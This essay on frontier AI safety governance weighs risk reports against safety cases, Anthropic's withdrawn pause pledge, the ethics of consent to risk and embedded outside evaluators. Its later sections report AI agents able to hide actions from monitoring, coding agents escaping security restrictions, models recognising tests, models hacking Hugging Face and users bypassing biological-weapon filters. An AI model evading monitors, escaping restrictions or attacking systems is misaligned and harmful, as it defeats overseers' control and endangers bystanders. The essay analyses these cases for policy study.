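The report should give readers all the significant inside information they need to estimate the risk, but the company does not have to estimate it for them. The company would publish a rule for what it redacts, and outside experts with no financial interest in the company would check the redactions and comment publicly on whether they hid key evidence. Ideally, outsiders would also write the report, working inside the company with an employee's access but independently of its management. Greenblatt admits that staff might then share less bad news with one another, for fear that it would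 appear in the report.

Greenblatt also argues against making publishing a report a condition of releasing a model. Companies are usually in a hurry to release, so employees would write any document required for release quickly and badly. By then the company has probably been using the model internally, where he thinks most of the risk lies. The requirement also wouldn't cover a model that the company never released. He prefers a report every quarter, or within a month or so of each release.

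The drawback is that a company may use or release a model before outsiders read about its dangers. Greenblatt accepts this as long as AI improves gradually and the company's safeguards are already strong enough for any model it might train in the next six months. If progress sped up sharply, companies could not maintain that margin and would have to report more often.

A quarterly report is therefore a poor way to authorise a particular release. No launch has to wait for the report, which allows more careful work but also means the report cannot delay a launch.

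### Thresholds that a company cannot afford to cross

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), writing for himself and not for Anthropic, describes the kind of distortion that Greenblatt feared. As most people understood the old policy, it required Anthropic to protect its weights against states once its models crossed the next capability thresholds, which its leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without a pause or something close to one.

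Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have done Anthropic great damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expects staff to write more honestly when their only task is to describe the risk.

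He does credit the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons, which took work from many departments that had other priorities. He concludes that a public goal works well when it is ambitious but achievable. When staff cannot achieve it, they either gamble on long shots or hope the deadline never comes.

Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause rests on the "grey zone", the period when a company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 protections. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

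Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would look alarmist, while some rivals close behind it would see an opportunity. It might also lose influence, since a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning. He accepts that pausing alone could someday be right, and he has written privately about when, but he doesn't trust anyone to define the circumstances in advance.

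His evidence about distorted judgement deserves weight because it is unflattering to his employer, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Any rule that attaches serious consequences to a finding gives assessors a reason to avoid that finding. If students marked their own exams, the pass mark would distort their marking, but the school could bring in an examiner instead of dropping the pass mark.

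Karnofsky favours outside review but calls it high-stakes and experimental. Anthropic would struggle to answer an unfair reviewer without revealing secrets, and many potential reviewers have social ties to its employees or might receive donations from them. These problems make it hard to find a suitable reviewer quickly, but they don't show that Anthropic had to give up the safety standard.

In reply to Karnofsky, a critic who posts as aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to misjudge its models, people should doubt that the company can govern itself. Yet Anthropic, aysja objected, responded by committing itself to less. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance anyone feels to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. That is a fair defence of the executives, but ordinary reluctance is enough to sway a judgement about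 a borderline capability.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Greenblatt himself raises the most serious objection to risk reports. The evidence will probably be thin, and companies can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it. A company's inability to show that its model is safe would then sound like a reason to pause, but the same thin evidence could also be described as "no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like a reason to continue. If critics of the companies ask for risk reports instead of safety cases, they might end up with the conclusion that there is no compelling evidence of danger.

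Suppose the model of the company with 3,000 clean tests actually failed at twice the permitted rate. Running only 300 tests would have raised the chance of a clean record from 55% to 94%, and with a clean record the company could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of danger. Developers therefore benefit from testing less if they may proceed until somebody finds danger, whereas they need to test more if they have to prove safety.

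Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should stay with developers. He thinks people should object when a developer of highly capable models cannot make a safety case, and that developers should announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. A developer might also include its attempted safety case in the risk report, along with criticism of it. But he doubts that a poor safety case will provoke strong action, and he expects a focus on safety cases to make employees less likely to search for evidence of risk. He thinks outside groups should save their loudest campaigning for when the risk is high or there is compelling evidence of substantial risk.

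This reply assumes that nobody can reject the developer's safety case. If a regulator can reject a bad one, the developer has a reason to look for the weaknesses before the regulator does. Karnofsky would want something like this if governments were willing. When asked what regulation would make the risk low, he describes a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers have to make the case that risks are low. He and Greenblatt recommend risk reports mainly because they don't expect anyone to enforce the stricter demand soon.

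The grey zone also limits what a risk report can achieve. If even halting business might not persuade people of the danger, a company is unlikely to persuade them with a long document published while business continues. Williams and Freund likewise expect a weaker reaction to a high-risk report than to a broken promise. Karnofsky replies that using the old exception clause would have caused little alarm either, and would have taught other companies that they could drop safety commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

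Karnofsky once expected more of such announcements. In 2023 he worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies, and METR's introduction to the idea acknowledged that a developer might have to proceed because others were rushing ahead. It said such a developer should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was "no longer safe". He would now tone down the wording about immediate and unacceptable risk because he doubts that the evidence will be so clear, but a milder statement is easier to ignore.

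Karnofsky's argument is stronger when he describes a modest benefit of reports within a company, because he has seen it happen, unlike the hoped-for public reaction. Anthropic wrote a public account of its ASL-3 safeguards, and when employees later proposed changes to them, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the changes in the next version. He says this discourages changes that increase risk.

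### People who relied on the promise

The executive summary of RSP version 2.2 called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers believed this commitment, including Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute. She understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to keep them safe, according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

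Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a public exchange of this kind in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

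After version 3 appeared, Hubinger explained that he had been describing what the text required at the time, not whether Anthropic might change it. Habryka compares this to a website that promises never to share private messages, amends its privacy policy under a clause that allows it to, and then shares them. The clause may permit the change, but users would still feel that the website had broken its promise.

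Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise. He points out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that this revision took about a year of effort, so Anthropic could hardly change it at will. He thinks there is some truth in claims that people relied on the promise, but he has seen few details of who promised what and who made important plans because of it. He is right that there is little public evidence of harm. There is much better evidence that Anthropic encouraged that impression, including the company's own summary of the policy.

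Neither critic concludes that Anthropic had to keep the promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was correct. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of the RSP. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change early instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. He still wants the company to face consequences, because people relied on the promise and breaking it makes future cooperation between companies and governments harder.

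Anthropic's new policy asks readers to accept risk reports in place of a promise the company has just withdrawn. Outsiders can't check most of what a developer writes about its unreleased models and internal incidents, so the reports are less useful to readers who trust Anthropic less after the withdrawal. Mowshowitz now regards the company's commitments as statements of intent.

### Keeping, evading or dropping the pledge

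Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the pledge and paused, but it would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception clause, which would have given it an incentive to find that its marginal risk was small. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the pledge, explain why, and introduce new measures such as risk reports.

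Their comparison makes a good case for openly dropping the pledge rather than evading it, because critics then at least know what to criticize. The case against pausing is weaker, because it rests on Anthropic's prediction of what would happen if it fell behind. Williams and Freund agree that the underlying problem is real, since no company can keep the total risk low alone. But they don't estimate how much worse the world would be if Anthropic waited, and they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to wait.

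Dropping the pledge also leaves open what Anthropic does with its next model. A company can hold back a model it cannot show to be safe even if it has not promised to pause. Williams and Freund therefore show which policy is more honest, but each release decision needs a separate argument.

### Where the permission comes from

Greenblatt thinks a company that is notably more responsible than its rivals should usually not pause, because it can use its more powerful models to reduce the danger from everyone else. That reason would be equally strong if the company published nothing, so disclosure is not what justifies proceeding in his argument. He adds that the leaders of less responsible companies will probably reason the same way about themselves.

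He also counts the full risk a company imposes, even if a rival would have caused the same catastrophe anyway. He writes that if three people shoot someone at the same moment, each has committed murder. By that standard, a developer whose risk overlaps completely with its rivals' still imposes the full 2%, even though its release adds nothing to the total risk. Greenblatt can therefore want a responsible company to continue while holding it answerable for all the risk it creates.

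Karnofsky's reasons for continuing are the grey zone and Anthropic's competitors. Those competitors would be just as close behind if Anthropic kept every risk report secret. If the rest of the industry could be relied on to slow down, he thinks Anthropic perhaps should too, however honest its own reports were. Publishing the reports helps other people judge the decision to continue, but that decision depends on what competitors do.

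The same is true of Williams and Freund. They see honesty as a reason to drop a pledge that the company wouldn't keep, but they sympathize with proceeding because of the collective action problem. They add that a company with this excuse should push hard for regulation that would remove it, and they find that Anthropic has done less of this than its own reasoning calls for.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post noticed that version 3 requires a risk report to weigh the benefits against the risks, but does not require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to follow the result. Anthropic could apparently publish a finding that the risks outweigh the benefits, go ahead anyway, and still comply with its policy.

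Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse for almost any release when stopping would be expensive. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever accepts a long and costly pause.

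## Consent, warnings and people who never agreed to the risk

If competitors' conduct justifies deploying a model below the safety standard, the developer's disclosure isn't what makes the deployment permissible. Disclosure could make it permissible if the people at risk read it and agreed to take the risk. People accept known dangers when they ride motorcycles or have surgery, and others usually respect the choice. A developer that publishes its shortfall and then sells the model to willing customers seems to offer them the same kind of choice.

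Valid consent requires that a person have the relevant information, understand it, and have a real option to refuse. In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains, a single patient or research participant can veto some interventions even against the will of many. So for consent to be valid, refusing must stop the exposure. A factory that warns its neighbours about its smoke has not asked for their consent if they must breathe it whatever they answer.

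Consent also covers only the risk to the person who gives it. A passenger can accept the risk of riding with a reckless driver, but can't consent for the pedestrians the driver might hit.

### From the paying user to the public

The company with 3,000 clean tests has a model that may still fail seriously as often as once in 1,000 tasks. A paying user comes closest to giving valid consent. The company can tell her this upper bound, the failures it worries about and what it hasn't tested, but she could easily mistake the bound for the actual failure rate. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), points out that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. To refuse, the user needs another supplier, an older version of the model, or a way to do the work without it. She has little choice if every rival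 has the same shortfall.

An employer may understand the disclosure better than its employees do, and it can consent to losing its own money or data. But if it requires staff to use the model, an employee who refuses may lose her job. Clients whose records the model handles may not know that the employer uses it.

A bystander has even less say. A criminal might use the model to attack a hospital's computers and force it to shut down. Even if a patient there had read and understood the disclosure, she couldn't have refused the risk, because the criminal's access to the model didn't depend on her. The disclosure might have prompted the hospital to strengthen its defences, which would be a real benefit, but people who protect themselves against a risk haven't agreed to it by doing so. Hugging Face was a bystander of this kind when OpenAI's models hacked it in July 2026.

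A catastrophe could harm people who have never heard of the developer, including children too young to understand the warning. A government might have the authority to accept some risks on their behalf, as it does when it licenses a power station, but a company's customers do not, however many there are.

### Risks that nobody can ask permission for

Individual consent cannot be the only way to justify a risk. Every driver slightly endangers people who never agreed to it, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could drive. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". The same veto would block a model that met the company's standard, since a failure rate just below 1 in 10,000 still leaves some risk. A lack of consent therefore cannot be the only objection to releasing a model below the standard.

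Some philosophers replace actual consent with the agreement people would reach if they didn't know what position they would occupy in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk contrasts two versions of this idea. John Rawls thought people would choose the society whose worst position was as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected benefit, with each position weighted by its probability. Rawls's reasoning seems to weigh against deploying a model that brings wide benefits and a small chance of catastrophe, while Harsanyi's might favour it. Both sides would know the risk if the shortfall were published, but they would still disagree about whether to accept it.

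On a simpler view, a developer may impose a risk if the total expected benefit exceeds the total expected harm. Consent then matters only through its effects, and disclosure matters only if it improves the estimate or helps somebody reduce the harm. Hansson objects with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would instead give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, for an expected 10 deaths. Minimising expected deaths means sending the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

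Hansson also questions whether averages are a good guide to rare disasters. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 people a year will actually survive because of the rule, since luck evens out over many accidents. That doesn't happen with a nuclear war, and good results elsewhere would not make up for one. An expected-benefit argument is therefore more convincing for a model that causes frequent, small losses than for one that might cause a single catastrophe.

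John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues that imposing a risk can wrong someone even if no harm follows. In a 2012 article that the online law journal Jotwell reviewed, he compares a risk to a trap laid where somebody might walk. The trap takes away safe options whether or not anyone steps in it. By the same reasoning, a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the person she nearly hit.

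Jotwell's reviewer doubts that all risks take away options. If someone secretly fires a revolver at a person eating dinner and the chamber is empty, that person has the same options as before. A commenter adds a case in which a gun will kill a man only if he stays in his chair, while a contraption will kill him only if he moves. The contraption takes away far more options, but if he plans to stay seated, the gun is the more serious threat. These cases suggest that losing options is at most part of what makes imposing a risk wrong.

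If Oberdiek is right, a developer cannot defend an unjustified release by pointing out later that nothing went wrong. Disclosure would help somewhat, because people can avoid some dangers they know about. A user who knows that a model deletes files can keep her files away from it, but she can't arrange her life to avoid a possible pandemic.

Oberdiek accepts that imposing a risk may still be justified. Anyone who defends a right against risk has to allow this, because otherwise the right would forbid all ordinary activities. Sune Holm calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) and examines two replies. One sets a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other lets people infringe rights as long as they owe compensation for doing so.

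Both replies work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a gap in a model's biological safeguards adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, the added risk to each is:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 million a year

Hansson reports that the most common proposals for ignoring a lethal risk set the limit at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1 million. Even if the gap stayed open for 80 years, each person's risk would only just reach 1 in 1 million. The release would therefore pass a threshold for individual risk, although the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Compensation doesn't solve the problem either, because the dead can't receive it. At $10 million per death, the developer would owe $10 trillion for a million deaths.

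In *Risk and Rights* (2012), Klaus Steigleder argues that the rights of those who impose risks count too. A developer could claim a right to sell its product, but that is a weak reason for deploying it now if the developer could meet the safety standard by waiting a few months.

### What a fair exchange would require

Hansson also starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. It isn't enough for someone else to gain more than the victim loses, because society could then sacrifice one person for the convenience of others. Requiring every risk to benefit each person who faces it would be too strict, because a stranger's car trip puts pedestrians at risk without benefiting them.

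Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. For example, someone who lives near one factory accepts its emissions and buys the products of a second factory, whose neighbours accept its emissions and buy from the first. The exchange must also be fair. Otherwise a society could give dangerous jobs to one class of workers, leave them barely better off than they would be outside society, and keep the gains for everyone else. He concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who faces it.

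This view best explains how benefits could justify proceeding without consent. The developer would have to give a reason for endangering each person beyond the risk being small. In the biological example, if avoiding one expected death is worth $10 million, the risk to each person is equivalent to losing about 12.5 cents a year. A widely used model could easily be worth more than that, even to people who never use it but get better medicines because others do.

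However, this calculation depends on the developer knowing that the risk is 1 in 10,000, and a developer with a shortfall often lacks the evidence for such a figure. If it could rule out only risks above 1 in 100, people would need to gain as much as $12.50 a year each, and those in countries where few can use the model might not gain that much. Using a price per death suited to small accidents is also doubtful for an event that kills a million people.

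The developer may count only the benefits that people would lose if it waited or chose a safer option. If it could block dangerous biology questions and keep the model useful for almost everything else, allowing those questions would add risk and give most people very little benefit. The case for release would be much stronger during a deadly outbreak if the model could speed up a vaccine, because the release would protect the same people it endangered, and more people would die if it were delayed. Even then, giving access only to vaccine researchers might provide most of the benefit with much less risk. Disclosure lets outsiders check how the developer weighed the benefits and risks, but the benefits still have to justify the release.

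### The warning on the tire

American courts have long dealt with manufacturers that disclose a danger and sell the product anyway. Many courts draw on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and scholars. Under comment j to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, a seller could assume that customers would heed a warning, and a product that was safe when they followed it wasn't defective.

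The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, rejects that approach. Comment l to section 2 says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". Under the comment, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a danger out of its product must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk. Users may never see the warning, be inattentive, or have little motivation to obey it.

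The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) applied this rule in a case where nobody claimed the warning was inadequate. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded and injured him. A label on the tire warned against this combination and against leaning over the tire, and it showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez leaned over the tire despite the warning. He thought the rim was the right size because he had just taken a 16-inch tire off it, and a co-worker testified that the shop's mounting machine didn't work.

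Goodrich could have used a stronger bead, the steel-wired edge that holds a tire to its rim. Its own expert testified that on the wrong rim, the existing bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the stronger one would hold until at least 130. Competitors had adopted the stronger bead by the early 1980s. The Texas Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the jury's finding that the tire was defective. It treated the warning as one factor for the jury to weigh, which could not by itself settle whether the tire was defective.

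The four dissenters accepted comment l but thought that the label left no significant risk. Only one other person had claimed an injury from a tire with such a label, and the stronger bead would have reduced but not eliminated the danger of an explosion. Their argument suggests a sensible limit to the rule, since a warning that people nearly always follow may protect them better than an imperfect redesign.

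The same reasoning applies to an AI model, whether or not a court would treat it as a product. A developer that could reasonably fix a weakness but only publishes it is in much the same position as Goodrich. A developer that can't fix the weakness has a better defence because, under comment l, adequate warnings are normally enough when no safer design is reasonable. But it would have to explain why blocking some capabilities or delaying the release was not a reasonable alternative. Warnings also don't protect against a user who wants to cause harm.

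### Letting warned users choose

In *Danger Is My Business* (2014), the legal scholar Richard Ausness defends selling some products that are less safe than they could be. He argues that since adults may go hang gliding, they should also be able to buy a cheaper product with fewer safety features. Some buyers are more skilled than the average user, or will use the product in a way that makes a particular safeguard pointless. If manufacturers had to include every safeguard, these buyers would pay for protection they didn't want.

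A New York case that Ausness discusses, *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), limits when a manufacturer may let the buyer decide whether to include a safety feature. The buyer must know the product and the safety features available for it. The product must have some uses for which it isn't unreasonably dangerous without the feature, and the buyer must be able to weigh the risks and benefits for its own use. In that case, a bus company had declined to buy reversing alarms, and a reversing bus hit one of its drivers, who had not made that choice. The court ruled that the bus was not defective. Ausness acknowledges that an employer that declines safety equipment saves money while its workers bear the added risk.

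American law also tolerates some risks to bystanders. Ausness counts firearms among the inherently dangerous products whose makers are generally not strictly liable (liable without proof of negligence) if they warn of hidden dangers. This rule is about who pays damages, so a developer who cited it as a precedent would not show that the people at risk had consented or received anything in return.

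### Lost files and a released pathogen

Suppose the company's model is a coding assistant whose only serious failure is deleting its user's files, and the company discloses that this may happen as often as once in 1,000 tasks. A self-employed programmer who gives it 20 tasks a day for 250 days a year might lose files about five times a year, compared with once every two years at the standard's limit. If she backs up her work every day, she would lose at most five days' work a year. If the assistant saves her five minutes per task, she gains about 417 hours a year, or 52 eight-hour days.

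She can reasonably accept that bargain because the disclosure tells her to keep backups, and she can end the risk by no longer using the assistant. The company should still make the assistant ask before it deletes anything, if that is inexpensive and effective, because comment l favours a safer design even when users have read the warning. Her consent no longer covers the risk once she gives the assistant access to a client's database.

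Suppose an AI company discloses that determined users can get past its filter for questions about biological weapons. Ten million customers read the notice, understand it and keep their subscriptions. They are about 0.125% of the 8 billion people a pandemic could reach. Even their consent is doubtful, because cancelling would not make them any safer.

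## How publishing a shortfall could lead to correction, and where it fails

Publishing a warning cannot get the consent of people who never read it, but it might still protect them if someone who does read it gets the fault fixed. For example, an outside researcher might find a mistake in the developer's tests, and a regulator or large customer might then press the developer to withdraw the model. If that happened reliably, a developer could defend its release by arguing that the danger would be short-lived.

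Publishing a shortfall leads to correction only if six things happen in turn. The developer must describe the shortfall fully, someone must be able to check the description, and readers must understand it. At least one of those readers must have the power to act and must use it before the harm occurs. The developer must then change course.

If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all six succeed about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Suppose a release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and a successful correction removes all of it. A 26% chance of correction lowers the risk to about 1.5%. If the developer's standard allowed only 0.2%, correction would have to succeed 90% of the time, and each step about 98% of the time. The whole sequence can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, so a single step below 90% would keep the risk above the standard.

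### Describing the gap

Readers can recognise a shortfall only if they know what the standard required. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would score 51%, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying the others.

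Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. A developer with a policy like this may never have to disclose a shortfall, because nobody can show that it has one.

These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But outsiders who want to hold a developer to its standard have little else to rely on.

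The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the researchers had changed some of the questions since the previous year. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, gives OpenAI one point on the first 28 questions, which concern training data and the computing power, energy and water that went into the models. OpenAI earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it.

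Most of those 28 facts reveal little about whether a model is dangerous, so a low score isn't evidence of a hidden shortfall. A developer could also score well while leaving out the one failed test that mattered. But one of the index's rules would suit safety disclosures. A developer that cannot estimate its energy use still gets the point if it states what information it lacks and why.

SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases is more relevant because it concerns safety results. Of 857 releases, 31 had specific results, and only nine of those had them by launch. Readers could therefore have used such results to question the decision to launch in about 1% of releases.

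Companies listed in London have a longer record of publishing their departures from a standard. They must follow a code of good corporate governance or explain why they don't, a system known as "comply or explain". Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code frequently gave generic explanations. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed all the others.

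An exception can therefore be a good decision, and a developer's might be too. It is discouraging, though, that companies got away with giving boilerplate explanations to shareholders, who can vote against directors. The public has no vote at an AI company. Poor governance also costs shareholders money fairly soon, whereas a developer could give empty explanations for years before a rare disaster exposed them. But there are so few frontier developers that researchers and journalists could read every explanation closely, which no one could do for hundreds of annual reports.

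### Checking from inside the company

Outsiders can test a released model, but much of what a developer might disclose concerns things they cannot see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of testing only the finished model. Some of the worst dangers may arise before release, while the company uses the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, argues that evaluators need to work inside the company with an employee's access.

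METR and Redwood Research tried a version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a flaw that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a possible way for its coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

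This is good evidence that showing a problem to outsiders can lead to a correction. However, nearly all of the disclosure was private. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Keeping the details secret made sense while an attacker could have used them. But OpenAI apparently fixed the flaws before the public knew about them, so the case does not show that publishing a shortfall works.

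In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They covered four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the training and controls that restrain them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
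- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

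OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The details differ by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a few models, at least one of them unreleased, and to their unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the company agreed to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out.

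### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans to publish two reports under terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

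Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give a complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. These rights improve on the terms METR and Redwood accepted in the summer.

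Suppose an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a required safety test. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo couldn't prove it, readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but they might not learn what. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee but not publish the result. Readers of the public reports would learn more about released models than about internal ones, where Apollo thinks some of the worst dangers may arise.

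Critics object that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees with bad news about the company would have the most reason to avoid OpenAI's involvement. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly.

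OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Some restrictions are reasonable, since developers fear that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. But the critics are right about the pledge, because Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

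A more important problem here, which Mowshowitz raises, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine only models, tests and monitoring. OpenAI could therefore cooperate fully with all four and still fall short of its safety standard in a way none of them was looking for.

More access wouldn't help much without time to use it. When OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

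### Readers who correct too little

Virtually every policy meant to limit conflicts of interest includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's bias can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by asking people to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, received suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers earned more for high guesses learned of the conflict.

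Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict guessed further below the advice, by about $6 instead of about $3. But that extra $3 of scepticism did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration, so disclosure raised the average guess from about $17 to about $18.

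Cain and colleagues gave two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The advisers expected listeners to discount their advice, so they inflated it, and they felt morally free to mislead someone who had been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments and found that showing people unbiased advice next to the biased advice was a remedy.

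Later experiments disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but let advisers build a reputation. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed experiments in which feedback, sanctions or social norms seemed to prevent the harmful effects. They think many of these favourable results came from situations that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose.

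Disclosing a safety shortfall is different from disclosing a conflict of interest. When an adviser reveals that she profits from a high guess, the listener must still work out how much to subtract. But readers can calculate the bound of 1 in 1,000 themselves if a developer publishes 3,000 clean tests, whatever the developer's motives. The experiment applies better to vague disclosures. Like the guesser, someone who reads that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability knows she should adjust but not by how much.

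Moral licence is plausible inside a company too. Staff who have published a gap may feel that anyone who keeps using the model has accepted it, and may then work less urgently to close it. The experiments can't show how large this effect would be at a frontier developer, which has lawyers, repeat customers and expert readers. The remedy that helped in the laboratory, a second opinion, transfers more easily to a developer. Readers would get one from an independent assessment published beside the developer's own, as long as redactions didn't remove the points on which the two differed.

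### Customers who can walk away

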